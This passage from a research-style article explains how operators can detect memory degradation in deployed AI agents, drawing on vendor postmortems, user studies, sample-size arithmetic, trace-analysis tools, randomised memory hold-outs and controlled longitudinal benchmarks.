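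There is some evidence for adaptive thinking as a cause. On Hacker News, Cherny, posting as bcherny, described five transcripts from a different user. Telemetry confirmed that every request had used high effort, which ruled out the lower default. Claude had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as an API version number, but had been correct on turns with deep reasoning. The postmortem does not mention this problem. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a developer's account of the affair, suggests that the idle-session bug may have caused it. That seems doubtful, because the bug deleted reasoning that the model had already produced, and these turns had none to delete.

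It is easy to match a sound measurement to the wrong cause. Another user, Sean Swanson, had analyzed 119,866 requests and found that from 6 March Claude Code mostly kept text in the cache for five minutes instead of an hour. After the postmortem, *Thinking Depth Regression* attributed this to the idle-session bug. But the bug arrived 20 days after the cache change, which an Anthropic engineer had already confirmed was deliberate. Cherny added that turning off telemetry could also shorten the cache time. Some of the users missing from Anthropic's telemetry were therefore using a slightly different product from the users it covered.

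### Two investigations in 2025

Anthropic had a similar problem the year before. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which it published in September 2025, describes three overlapping faults in its servers. One fault sent some requests to the wrong type of server. It affected 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 at first, then rose to 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so a few users had persistent trouble while others had none.

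In an earlier incident, too, the first reports looked like normal variation, and evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. One of the faults, in a compiler, appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing of its live systems, but seven months later its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the problems users were reporting.

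OpenAI investigated complaints about its coding agent, Codex, in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that there was no single large cause. The Codex team searched logs for correlations between users' hourly return rates and details such as software version and hardware. Some older hardware stood out slightly, and tests on each type of hardware supported this finding, so OpenAI removed the older hardware.

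Unlike Anthropic in April 2026, OpenAI found an effect of memory, though only within sessions. When a conversation nearly fills the space available to the model, Codex replaces it with a summary and continues, which is called compaction. Evaluations confirmed that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose. A growing share of sessions also used compaction, so average performance could have fallen from month to month even if compaction did no more damage per session than before. OpenAI changed the software to avoid summarizing summaries and began advising users to start new conversations when they could.

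## How often does lost memory show up in ordinary use?

Memory loss harms only requests that need the missing fact, whereas two of the three faults in Claude Code could affect any request. An assistant that has forgotten the 600-euro grocery budget still gives the user good help with a cover letter or a train connection, and those sessions are logged as successes. So how visible memory loss is in a trace depends on how often people need something from an earlier session, which was seldom in the two studies that counted this in real conversations.

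### The MemUse trial

*MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) reports a four-month trial of "Luke", a diary companion that ran on GPT-4.1-mini from November 2025 to February 2026. Forty paid participants each spent at least an hour a month writing to it about whatever they liked, at around 2,000 words a month. They rated the resulting 1,872 sessions from 1 to 7.

The software randomly assigned each session one of seven memory conditions. In the first, the model saw only a running summary of at most 150 words, which it rewrote after every session. Three conditions added earlier exchanges to that summary, either all of them or the 10% or 50% that a separate model ranked most important. In the other three, the software searched the same 10%, 50% or 100% of exchanges and added the ten closest matches.

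Sumida and colleagues also ran the seven conditions on three existing tests, which ask factual questions about long conversations. Average accuracy rose from 19.7% with the summary alone to 70.1% with the full history, but satisfaction barely changed. After adjusting for each user's own average and spread, satisfaction in every condition was within 0.06 standard deviations of the summary condition, and it was slightly lower with the full history than with the summary.

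These ratings come from 1,270 sessions by 29 users. Sumida and colleagues removed 102 sessions without a valid condition and 57 without a rating. They then dropped two users who had submitted template or AI-written text (78 sessions) and nine who gave almost every session the same rating (365 sessions), since such ratings reveal little about which sessions were better. The result was the same for all 40 users and their 1,713 rated sessions, so dropping these users does not explain it.

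The trial was large enough to rule out differences of 0.25 standard deviations or more, but it had only a 21% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. Every condition included a summary, so the trial tested only what extra memory adds to one. Users could also read summaries of their past conversations before they started.

The trial also did not test aging, because it compared larger memories with smaller ones from the same period rather than comparing a memory with its own earlier state. If all seven conditions had deteriorated equally between November and February, the differences between them would have stayed at zero.

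Sumida and colleagues report the number of sessions in each condition and how much people wrote each month. Sessions per user fell from 13.4 in November to 10.3 in February, while words per session rose from 152 to 245. With the full history, the model's input was 5.8 times as long in the fourth month as in the first. They give no monthly figures for satisfaction or recall, so the paper contains no aging curve, but anyone could calculate one from the conversations and ratings they released. The monthly groups are small, though: after filtering, the summary condition has 61 sessions in November and 50 in February, and the full-history condition has 30 and 64. By a rough calculation, the gap between the two conditions would have to change by about 0.8 standard deviations between November and February to be detected reliably.

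### How often people refer back

Sumida and colleagues had GPT-5.4 search all 1,872 transcripts for explicit signs that memory mattered. People then checked each candidate and confirmed 147 events. In 62, the user repeated something from before ("As I mentioned"), and in 11 the user asked whether Luke remembered. In 66, Luke brought up the past unprompted, and in 8 the user remarked on its memory. These events make up 1.4% of user turns. Four of the five existing tests in their comparison attach a question to 15% to 24% of turns.

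Sumida and colleagues put the share of sessions with such an event at about 3.5%, but that figure probably covers only the moments that users cued. Luke's unprompted recalls alone occurred in at least 63 different sessions, or 3.4% of the total, so the share for all types must be higher unless the two kinds almost always occurred in the same sessions. It can be at most 7.9%, which would be the share if no session had more than one event.

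When users cued the agent's memory, the reply usually showed no sign of it. In the filtered data, this happened in 37 of the 48 sessions with such a cue, but those 37 were only 2.9% of all 1,270 sessions.

The search counted only explicit cues. GPT-5.4 read each transcript without the earlier ones, so it could not detect when a reply should have used an earlier fact that nobody mentioned. The June request for a meal plan would not have counted, because the user never says "remember my budget". Sumida and colleagues also tried to measure this unstated dependence. They gave GPT-5.4 summaries of past sessions and had it rate, from 0 to 3, how much each of 1,251 sessions needed earlier context. About 35% scored above 0, but only 2.4% scored 2 or 3. Sessions in this diary therefore seem to depend slightly on memory fairly often, but rarely depend on it strongly.

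*RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for ten people who used a companion app for up to 120 days. In a random sample of their messages, 3.4% depended on something outside the current thread, or 1.3% excluding messages that referred to something still on the screen. Both figures are lower bounds, because the checking procedure could reject a proposed link to the past but never add one. The share of sessions that depend on memory would be higher, since a session usually contains several messages. If each session had six messages and the need for memory arose independently in each one, the share would be between 8% and 19%. Such messages probably cluster, which would lower it.

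The need for memory also varied between people. Three of the ten sent no sampled message that required it, and Behnam and colleagues found that demand was concentrated in the longest relationships. If demand also grows within a single relationship, the resulting drop in success can look like aging. For example, if an assistant's success rate is always 37 points lower on requests that need memory, raising the share of those requests from 1% to 5% lowers its overall success rate by about 1.5 points, even though its memory is no less reliable.

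Other products use memory far more often. *MEM-STRESS* (2026) describes a stress-management chatbot built around data from a wearable device. Remembered activity came up in 72% of its sessions and remembered sleep in 68%, partly because the opening prompt asked for them. In the simulated conversations of *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026), assistants that had received facts about the user used them in 40% to 81% of conversations, depending on the model. These figures measure use rather than dependence, because an assistant can mention a fact that the user did not need. But a coding agent that reads its project notes at the start of every session may well depend on them most of the time. The 3.5% figure comes from a diary companion, so an operator would have to measure the share for its own product.

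### Facts that a model can recall but does not use

Even when a message depends on memory, the reply may not show whether the model remembers. Sumida and colleagues took 72 of the cases in which users had referred to something earlier and wrote 316 factual questions about what they meant. GPT-4.1-mini answered 78.8% of the questions correctly with the full history in its prompt. When it replied to the user's message with the same history, it mentioned only 7.9% of the facts that the questions covered.

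In one case, a user planned to relax with the music Luke had recommended. The model's reply wished the user "some calm and comfort" from the music but named no artist. When asked directly, the model listed Bruno Mars and four Japanese musicians.

The 71-point gap exaggerates the failure, because Luke's instructions called for one or two sentences and a friendly reply of that length does not have to list every artist. So Sumida and colleagues rely mainly on a more lenient measure, whether the reply shows any memory of the topic. With the full history, 22.2% of the 72 replies did, while 28 were generic and 17 invented details. Newer models scored higher, at 52.1% for GPT-5.5 and 37.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but their scores did not rise consistently with the amount of memory either.

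The model that judged replies for this gentler measure seems to give higher scores for phrases such as "as you mentioned" whether or not the details are right. When Sumida and colleagues told GPT-4.1-mini to cite remembered details, its score rose by 16 points even when it had only the summary.

They split the task in two to locate the problem. One call to GPT-4.1-mini listed relevant details from the history, and a second was given that list and wrote the reply. The list contained the right facts in 48 cases, but the reply left them out in 77% of those. These failures occurred at the use stage, since the facts had already been stored and found.

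A failure at the use stage can hide losses at the earlier stages. When GPT-4.1-mini had only the summary instead of the full history, its accuracy on direct questions fell from 78.8% to 44.9%, but the share of its ordinary replies that showed memory of the topic barely changed, from 22.2% to 23.6%. If a memory store decayed from the full history to a short summary, someone reading the conversations would see no change. The loss would be more visible if the model made better use of its memory.

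### Satisfaction in the sessions where memory mattered

In the 48 sessions where users cued memory, satisfaction was 0.56 standard deviations higher when the reply showed memory of the topic. Accuracy on direct questions was not linked to satisfaction.

The evidence for this link is moderate at best and rests on 16 users and 11 successful sessions. One method of estimating the uncertainty gives a range from 0.12 to 0.98, while a more conventional one gives −0.07 to 1.19, which includes zero, meaning no effect. Success also wasn't randomly assigned, so a livelier conversation might have produced both the better reply and the higher rating.

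If the link is causal, success in all 37 unsuccessful sessions would have raised mean satisfaction across the 1,270 sessions by about 0.016 standard deviations, far less than the trial could detect. The trial's flat averages are therefore compatible with users caring a good deal about memory when they invoke it.

Satisfaction is also an unreliable sign of recall. In *Enhancing Long-term RAG Chatbots with Psychological Models of Memory Importance and Forgetting*, Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara (2025) raised satisfaction by keeping emotionally engaging memories and forgetting most of the conversation. An operator who tracked only ratings could mistake a large loss of facts for an improvement.

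### How many sessions it takes to see a decline

Memory loss is harder to detect in an average over all sessions when a smaller share of them depends on memory. *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* (Das, Lee and Sinha, 2024) shows that when a change affects only some cases in an online experiment, the average effect equals the effect in the affected cases multiplied by their share.

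As an illustration, suppose that accuracy on memory-dependent sessions falls by 37 points, a size of decline that controlled tests have produced, and that these are 3.5% of all sessions. Overall success then falls by 0.035 × 37, or about 1.3 points. An operator wants to detect this by comparing a group of sessions with intact memory and a group with degraded memory. Select Statistics' *Comparing Two Proportions* gives the number of independent sessions needed in each group:

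$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates. The value $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$ limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and $z_\beta = 0.84$ gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. From a baseline of 70%,

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.687 \times 0.313)}{(0.013)^2} \approx 20{,}000.$$

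Now suppose that the operator asks the agent questions that depend on its memory, and accuracy falls from 95% to 58%. The same formula gives

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.58 \times 0.42)}{(0.37)^2} \approx 17.$$

The 17 is approximate. A variant of the formula in *Statistical primer* gives 20, and *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* describes this kind of approximation as suitable from about 30 per group. Still, direct questions need roughly a thousandth as many observations. Almost all of that gap comes from dilution. Spreading the effect over all sessions makes it about 29 times smaller, and the formula divides by the square of the effect, so the operator needs more than 800 times as many sessions.

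The result therefore depends heavily on the share of sessions that need memory. The table varies only that share and holds the 70% baseline and the 37-point fall constant.

| Share of sessions that depend on memory | Where the share comes from | Fall in overall success | Sessions per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | MemUse, strong dependence | 0.9 points | 42,000 |
| 3.5% | MemUse, explicit cues | 1.3 points | 20,000 |
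| 7.9% | MemUse, upper limit for explicit events | 2.9 points | 4,000 |
| 35.4% | MemUse, any dependence | 13.1 points | 210 |

The last row is too optimistic, because losing memory would probably cause a fall of less than 37 points in sessions that need it only slightly. All four rows are also calculated as if the grader detects every failure. If it misses half of them, the measured fall is half as large and the operator needs about four times as many sessions, or 80,000 in the second row.

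Comparing only the memory-dependent sessions could help, but picking them out is hard to automate. Behnam and colleagues gave a model each message and the three before it and asked whether the reply needed memory. The model did barely better than chance. At the threshold they chose, it caught 6 of the 40 messages that needed memory and raised 40 false alarms. Searching for explicit cues is more precise, but it misses messages that need memory and contain no cue. The frequency of cues may also change as memory fails, because users who have to repeat themselves will say "as I mentioned" more often and users who have given up will stop asking.

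### Repeated sessions from the same user

The formula assumes that every session is independent. Sessions from one person resemble each other, because the same skills, habits and memory store lie behind all of them, so a second session from a user adds less information than a first session from someone new. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives the standard correction, developed for cases such as cows from the same herd. One multiplies the sample size by the design effect

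$$D = 1 + (b - 1)\rho$$

where $b$ is the number of sessions per user and $\rho$ measures how alike one user's sessions are, from 0 for no more alike than anyone else's to 1 for identical. In MemUse, users averaged about 47 sessions. With an assumed $\rho$ of 0.1, $D$ is 5.6, and the 20,000 sessions become 112,000 per group, from about 2,400 users.

The requirement rises further when some people use the agent much more than others. One of the ten people in RealCompanion sent 46% of the messages. If sessions were spread as unevenly as those messages, the requirement would rise to about 300,000 under Stevenson's version of the formula for groups of different sizes.

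Standard errors for direct questions need a similar correction when many of the questions concern the same memory store. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that on a reading test with several questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Reducing the correct error to the naive figure would take about nine times as much data.

Comparing each user's early and late sessions would reduce the noise, much as Miller recommends comparing two models question by question, but it would not remove the confounders.

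### Why more sessions do not settle the question

A large provider can meet any of these requirements. Anthropic's study of long-standing users drew on about a million conversations from a single week. With a million sessions per group and a design effect of 5.6, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.15 points, so a fall of 1.3 points would be easy to detect.

However, the standard error covers only random noise, and confounding remains at any sample size. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) describes a related danger, the Big Data Paradox, in which a very large sample with a small flaw in its collection makes people confident in a wrong answer. Two huge surveys overestimated vaccination by double digits even though both took steps against selection bias.

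For a diary companion like Luke, several known confounders could also hide the 1.3-point fall from lost memory. The 4-point advantage of Anthropic's long-standing users is three times as large and in the opposite direction. In the earlier rough calculation, the growth of personal use on Claude.ai would raise overall success by 1.2 points in three months. If that rise coincided with the fall from lost memory, the log would show a net fall of only 0.1 points. More sessions would make that figure more precise but would not separate the two effects.

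## What can traces reveal with better analysis or with randomisation?

Many things besides an agent's memory can change over the same months. To tell a failing memory apart from these other changes, an operator can look in the traces for signs more specific than success or failure, or vary the memory that some sessions receive and compare the results.

### AgingBench's telemetry mode

The AgingBench software includes a telemetry mode, which looks for aging in the traces of a deployed agent. It can read, for example, the session files that Claude Code saves on a developer's computer. The details below apply to version 0.3.0, the first public release, which came out on 25 May 2026 (AgingBench's *Changelog*, 2026).

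The software has no list of correct answers, so it infers each mechanism from indirect signals, mostly in the tool calls. The table pairs each of the main signals from AgingBench's *Docs* with a harmless event that could also produce it.

| Mechanism | Signals in the trace | A harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Prompts fill more of the space available to the model; tool calls contain fewer specific values, such as dates and file paths | The user brings longer documents or broader tasks |
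| Interference | The mix of tools moves away from that of the early sessions; fewer names from earlier sessions recur | The user finishes one project and starts another |
| Revision | The agent uses a value that a later tool result has replaced | The user asks for the old version back |
| Maintenance | Success, reply length or response time changes after an event such as a new model | The new model writes longer replies but has lost no facts |

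The revision signal is the most convincing, because the trace can show that a value is out of date. Suppose a calendar tool gives a meeting's time as 2 p.m. on Monday and 3 p.m. on Wednesday. If the agent enters 2 p.m. in an invitation on Friday, the software can detect the error without an outside answer key. When a trace lacks tool results, the software looks for values that the agent changed and then changed back. As a last resort, it searches for English phrases in which users correct the agent. The 600-euro grocery budget came up in conversation, not in a tool result, so the software might detect its loss only if the user complained.

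Each mechanism also gets a coverage verdict, which rates the amount of evidence as strong, adequate, weak or underpowered, or reports that no test fired. For instance, no revision test can fire if no value ever changed. The verdict keeps readers from mistaking a low score on a trace with little evidence for good health.

The software then picks one headline measure. If the trace contains outcomes, such as accepted or reverted code changes, it reports a half-life in sessions. Without outcomes, it compares how the agent handled the same task at different times. If no task recurs, it looks for a rise in the combined signals over at least three sessions, and then for growing damage across at least three events such as model changes. If none of these applies, it reports "not measurable".

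The software flags aging if performance falls by at least 10% between the first and last measurements, or by more than 0.01 per session on a scale from 0 to 1. It also flags aging if behavior on repeated tasks changes by more than 10%, if the combined signals rise by more than 0.01 per session, or if the damage from at least three events keeps growing. Some of these thresholds are easy to cross by chance. An agent that succeeds in two sessions and fails in the third has a fitted slope of −0.5 per session, fifty times the threshold for falling performance, so the coverage verdict matters as much as the flag.

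The telemetry guide in AgingBench's code repository recommends this mode for finding out whether a deployed agent is aging, but its list of future work includes comparing the telemetry signals with scores from controlled tests. The software's 85 or so telemetry tests check that the code runs as intended, not whether its flags are right.

The developers write that controlled tests identify a mechanism against known answers, whereas telemetry triangulates, combining several indirect signals to narrow down the explanation. They consider the revision and maintenance signals closer to the controlled versions than the other two signals are. On AgingBench's *Lifespan Check* page, they go further and describe findings about revision and maintenance as identification claims. That seems too strong for maintenance, because a production trace has no unchanged copy of the agent to compare against. In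 a controlled test, Zhu and colleagues have one, since they replace the model in one copy of an agent and leave it alone in another.

### When a repeated task changes for a good reason

The comparison of repeated tasks deserves a closer look, because most production traces contain no outcomes. The software groups user messages that have similar meanings and takes the first and last in each group. It then compares the tools the agent used and the wording of its replies. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of tools used on the two occasions, their overlap is

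$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

the number of tools in both sets divided by the number in either.

Suppose a developer asks an agent in January to repair a broken login page. The agent searches the code, reads a file and edits it. In June the page breaks again and the developer makes the same request. By then the operator has installed a better model, which takes the same three steps and then runs the tests before it replies. The two runs share three of the four tools, so $J$ is 0.75, a drop of 25%. Suppose also that the similarity of the wording falls by 15% because the new reply reports the test results. If the two drops count equally, behavior has changed by 20%, which is twice the threshold. The software therefore flags aging, although the agent has improved and its memory played no part.

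The opposite error is just as easy to construct. An agent plans a month's meals within 600 euros in March and within 900 euros in June, because it has confused the user's budget with the user's sister's budget. It uses the same tools both times and the plans differ mainly in the figures, so the measured change is close to zero. An agent that used the wrong budget both times would look perfectly consistent.

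An analyst can reduce these errors by comparing only repeats that the same model handled and that should have the same answer. For code, the analyst can also run the project's tests on both results. Without such checks, the comparison is more useful for choosing which sessions a person should read than for measuring a decline.

### Comparisons within users and around dated events

Following the same users over time still leaves learning, harder tasks and model updates mixed with memory. A sharper comparison uses two kinds of request from the same user. Suppose success on requests that depend on memory falls from 70% to 60% over six months, while success on the user's other requests rises from 70% to 75%. Subtracting the second change from the first gives

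$$(60 - 70) - (75 - 70) = -15 \text{ points}.$$

Anything that affects both kinds of request equally cancels out. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

This comparison assumes that, without any memory problem, the two success rates would have moved in parallel. That is doubtful here, because a new model may improve more at using stored facts than at other work, and a user who has learned to repeat the budget raises the success rate only for requests that need it. The analyst must also sort the requests by whether they need memory, and in RealCompanion a model did barely better than chance at recognizing messages that did.

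Before-and-after studies compare traces from before and after a dated event, such as a change of model or a move to new storage. They work best when the effect is sudden and nothing else changes around the same time. In Claude Code, a study of the fix for the idle-session bug would have had only three days of clean data before the fix and six after, because Anthropic made other changes on 7 and 16 April.

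Sessions that had never been idle for an hour could have served as a comparison group, since the bug did not affect them. If success had risen by 6 points in sessions with an hour's pause and by 1 point in those without one, the fix would have accounted for about 5 points. But an analyst could have made that comparison only after learning that an hour's pause mattered.

Event studies suit maintenance aging because it starts on a specific date. They are of little use for compression and interference, which usually build up gradually while the user is also gaining experience.

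### Memories that the search never returns

Some information is missing from traces, however well one analyzes them. Suppose the 600-euro budget is in the memory store, but the search never returns it when the user asks for a meal plan. Then the traces contain no meal plan made with the budget in the prompt, so they can't show how much the budget would have helped. *Causal Memory Policy* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) proves that this gap comes from how the traces are collected, so collecting more of them in the same way would not close it.

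They split the value $U$ of a memory $m$ for a request $q$ into two factors:

$$U(m \mid q) = P(m \text{ is retrieved} \mid q) \times U_R(m \mid q)$$

Here $U_R$ is how much the expected result improves when the prompt contains the memory instead of the entry that would otherwise take its place. For example, if having the budget in the prompt raises success by 50 points, but the search returns the budget for only one in five meal-plan requests, the memory's value is 10 points. If the search never returns it, its value is zero, even if it would have been useful.

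In that last case, the agent gives the same answers whether or not the budget is in the store, because the model's prompt is the same either way. By the non-identifiability theorem, every possible value of $U_R$ fits the results equally well. We can't learn anything about $U_R$ even by deleting and restoring this one memory at random, no matter how long the experiment runs.

The failure is easy to miss because the estimated value is zero instead of missing. A system that deletes memories with a low estimated value could permanently delete the budget. In Behnam and Wang's tests, simpler rules that delete the least used memories or those least similar to the question rarely picked a memory that a question required, because required memories tended to be used more than others.

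To find out how common the problem is, Behnam and Wang used LongMemEval and a similar set of questions, LoCoMo. The search could place up to six memories in the prompt. They repeatedly removed memories at random, each with a 10% chance, and recorded what the search returned. On LongMemEval, the search never returned 61 of the 113 memories that the questions required (54%). On LoCoMo, the share was 67%. With the memory system Mem0 it was 28%, but Mem0 returns 20 results instead of six, so the rates are not directly comparable.

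Returning more search results would help only if the missing memories ranked just below the cutoff. In Mem0, the search would have needed to return 138 of about 291 memories to recover half of the missing ones.

### Putting random memories in the prompt

Behnam and Wang's remedy is to reserve some slots in the prompt for memories that the software picks at random. In their main experiment, the search filled four of the six slots and random choice filled the other two. Over 90 runs, that gives 180 random slots, which the software distributes evenly among a pool of 32 memories, so each memory gets five or six. If it drew each memory independently, about a third of the pool would get fewer than five.

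The estimated value of a memory is then the difference between two averages:

$$\hat{U}_R(m) = \bar{Y}_{\text{shown}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{not shown}}$$

where $Y$ is the score of an answer. Because chance decides when a memory appears, the two sets of runs differ only randomly in other respects. The estimates are rough, though. For an agent that succeeds about half of the time, six runs with a memory and 84 without it leave a standard error of about 21 percentage points.

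In one case, the question was which streaming service the user had started using most recently. One memory needed for the answer mentioned a free trial of Disney+, but it ranked 23rd of 458 in the search. Removing memories from the store at random changed nothing in 90 runs, and this memory's estimated value was exactly zero. When the software put this memory in the prompt six times, the estimate was 0.70 (standard error 0.33) on a scale where 1 is a perfect answer.

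Across LongMemEval, Behnam and Wang measured how well the estimates separated required memories from unneeded ones. They used the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen required memory gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unneeded one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Estimates from randomly removing memories from the store scored 0.54, and those from randomly placing memories in the prompt scored 0.66. The two methods scored almost the same (0.655 and 0.658) on memories that the search returned in at least 80% of runs, so the gain came from memories that the search had rarely or never returned.

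An AUC of 0.66 is still modest, and the experiment had advantages that a live operator would lack. Behnam and Wang built the pool of 32 knowing which memories the questions required, and none of their practical rules for choosing a pool worked well. When they spread the 180 places over a full store of 487 memories, 64% of the memories were never shown. By their formula, showing every memory in that store five times would take about 1,200 runs. On LongMemEval, they also asked the same question in all 90 runs, which no real user would do, and scored each answer against a known correct one.

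The estimates also transferred poorly between questions. On LoCoMo, the AUC was 0.78 for the question on which the researchers had estimated a memory's value, but the estimates barely predicted the memory's contribution to later questions. A memory can even lower the score when it is shown without the other memories needed for the answer. One question asked for the total time a user had spent on video games, which was 140 hours. The sum required a memory that mentioned 10 hours on one game, but showing that memory lowered the average score by 0.26 because the model tended to report the part as the total.

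All of these experiments used benchmarks, not live users, and measured the value of single memories at one point in time. Nobody appears to have used the method to follow a decline, but the formula could be applied to one. Suppose the budget is worth 50 points when the search returns it, and the search returns it for 80% of meal-plan requests in March but only 20% in September. Its overall value has fallen from 40 points to 10, which would be interference aging. A trace that logs search results shows the fall from 80% to 20%, and the random places show whether that fall matters. If the budget's value when returned fell instead, the budget could be out of date or the model could be using it less well.

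### Random memory hold-outs

An operator can measure the effect of the accumulated memory as a whole by randomly choosing which memory the agent reads at the start of each session. Most sessions get the current memory, while a small share, the hold-out, gets an empty memory or a copy saved some months earlier. Because the choice is random, the groups have, on average, the same mix of users, tasks, dates and models.

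This breaks the tie between tenure and memory age, because a user of six months may now talk to an agent whose memory is one month old. Take the invented user whose success rate rose from 60% in January to 65% in June, although memory took away 1 point a month. If some June sessions run with January's memory, they succeed 70% of the time, because they keep five months of learning and updates without the damage to memory. The longitudinal memory effect since January is therefore

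$$\Delta = 65 - 70 = -5 \text{ points},$$

or −1 point a month.

The meaning of the comparison depends on which memory the held-out sessions use. If they use an empty one, the comparison measures whether the current memory helps. That benefit may shrink over the year because the memory is decaying, or because the user has started to ask for things that need it less. Running some June sessions with a copy of the memory from January avoids this problem, since both groups contain June's tasks. However, the January copy lacks everything the user said afterwards, so the harm from decayed old facts and the benefit of new ones can cancel out. To isolate aging, the operator has to look at requests that depend on facts from before January that are still true.

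Hold-out sessions also need a rule for where the agent saves its notes. If it saves them to the old copy of its memory, the current memory will lack what it learned in that session. It is better for the agent to read from the old copy and save to the current memory. Even then, if a user has to explain something again because the old copy lacks it, the conversation will differ slightly from the one they would have had with the current memory.

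A user who has learned to repeat the grocery budget will get a good meal plan with either memory. The hold-out correctly shows that losing the budget from memory no longer affects the plan, but it doesn't measure the user's extra work in repeating it.

Google's search advertising team faced a related problem when it studied how months of good or bad ads change people's willingness to click. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain that the immediate effect of a change to the ads was often much larger than the learned effect, and varied with seasons and software updates. They found it "basically impossible" to adjust for this variation with statistical models, so they changed the experiments instead.

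In one design, two random groups see different ads for months and then see the same ads. Any difference that remains comes from what people learned earlier. The other design gives results while the experiment is still running. Each day, the team shows the new ads to a fresh random sample of people who normally see the old ones, and compares them with a group that has seen the new ads all along. Both groups see the same ads that day, so any difference between them comes from their histories. A memory hold-out does the reverse, because the users' histories are alike and the memory differs that day.

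An operator could use the first design to measure the habits that a hold-out misses. It would randomly assign users to an agent with memory or one without for three months, then turn memory off for both groups for a few weeks. If one group then repeated their budgets and preferences more often than the other, the difference would show how using the memory had changed people's habits.

Analysts also need to choose the outcome measure carefully. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* gives the example of a search engine whose results get worse. People search more at first because they can't find what they need, and only later give up. Users of a forgetful assistant may likewise send more messages because they have to repeat themselves, so an operator who counted messages could mistake memory loss for growing interest.

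No published study appears to have given live users' sessions an earlier copy of their own memory. MemUse randomly varied the amount of memory in each session but not its age. *ConMem* (2026) generates two answers to the same request, one with a particular memory and one without, and an auditor judges whether the memory helped, harmed or made no difference. The answers are shown in random order so that a preference for the first or second doesn't affect the result. This comparison isolates the memory's effect on one answer, but it doesn't test whether an older store works worse than a younger one.

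### What randomization costs users

Filling places in the prompt at random pushes out memories that the search ranked as relevant. Behnam and Wang measured the effect on 30 LongMemEval questions, scoring each answer by its word overlap with the correct one. The average score fell from 0.223 to 0.197, a difference that could be due to chance. Scores rose on 14 questions, fell on 10 and stayed the same on six. The drop in the average came mainly from two questions that the agent had already answered well, so randomisation may do the most harm to users whose agents already have working memory.

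Hold-outs affect fewer sessions but can change each of them more. Suppose again that degraded memory lowers the overall success rate from 70% to 68.7%. If 5% of sessions get an earlier, intact copy, the operator needs about 10,000 hold-out sessions out of some 200,000. Each user contributes sessions to both groups, so differences between users largely cancel out. This avoids most of the increase in sample size that repeated sessions would otherwise require. At the rate of explicit memory cues in MemUse, about 350 of the 10,000 sessions would depend on memory. The earlier copy would help in some of those and hurt in others where it lacks a recent fact.

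That average harm is small, but a single missing fact can be dangerous. For the user with the shellfish allergy, an earlier copy of the memory might not list squid and octopus. It could also bring back something the user had since asked the agent to forget. An operator would have to keep health information and deletions the same in every group, so the experiment can't measure how well the memory preserves them. Users should also know about the experiment and be able to decline, although those who agree may differ from those who don't.

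An alternative is to generate the second answer in the background, as in *ConMem*, and show the user only the one based on the current memory. This takes computing time but puts no user at risk. However, it tests only a single reply, since the user never responds to the hidden one. It also suits questions, such as a request for a meal plan, better than actions, such as ordering groceries, which the agent shouldn't do once for each memory.

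## How does a controlled longitudinal test isolate memory effects?

A memory hold-out on live users puts some of them at risk and can need hundreds of thousands of sessions. A controlled longitudinal test avoids both problems by replacing the user with a prepared history, which fixes what the user says in every session. The agent's memory system processes the sessions in order, and researchers pause at intervals to ask questions with known answers. The revised AgingBench, which Zhu and colleagues published in November 2026, works this way and differs considerably from the first version, published in May.

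### Planting facts in a history

AgingBench's generator assembles histories from a library of prepared conversations and facts. The conversations come from LongMemEval and are adapted to six settings, including a researcher's assistant, a lifestyle assistant and a software developer's assistant. Zhu and colleagues rewrote them so that users reveal nothing about themselves that a test question could ask about. The generator then plants exchanges, each with one user message and one reply. The memory system receives a series of dated sessions that don't show which exchanges were planted.

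A standard history contains 12 facts, three values that keep changing, two values that never change, three chains of linked facts, and one set of items to count. The following examples come from a lifestyle assistant's 200-session history.

- **Facts.** The user mentions once that their library membership number is 46912. Twelve later messages give other people's numbers (an uncle's is 98723), and six more mention the library without giving a number.
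- **Revised values.** The user's coworking space has 40 versions. The correct answer is ZenCubicle after session 8 and OrbitHaven after session 200. As a control, the user's nutritionist is Zorbina throughout, and the software asks about both in the same form.
- **Chains.** To say where the company behind the user's budget app has its headquarters, the agent must combine three facts: the app is Fintrac, Zenthix developed it, and Zenthix is in Noveria City. A decoy chain describes another person's app, its developer and that developer's city.
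- **Counts.** The user names six vendors for a festival, one at a time. Six near misses include a vendor that the user considered but did not hire, and one that worked at a different event.

The generator records how these items relate in a graph: which value replaces which, which facts a chain depends on, and which items compete with the right answer. It uses the graph to compute the correct answer to every question at every checkpoint.

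### Writing, freezing and asking

The software passes the sessions to the memory system one at a time, and the memory changes after each one, as in a deployed agent: $M_{t+1} = U(M_t, H_t; \theta)$. Unlike in deployment, the generator supplies the dialogue $H_t$, which is identical for every system, and the settings $\theta$ stay fixed. Zhu and colleagues tested ten memory systems, including a plain search over raw exchanges, several systems that extract facts, and running summaries. For most combinations of system and model, they used 18 histories of 50 sessions each, with ten checkpoints between sessions 8 and 50.

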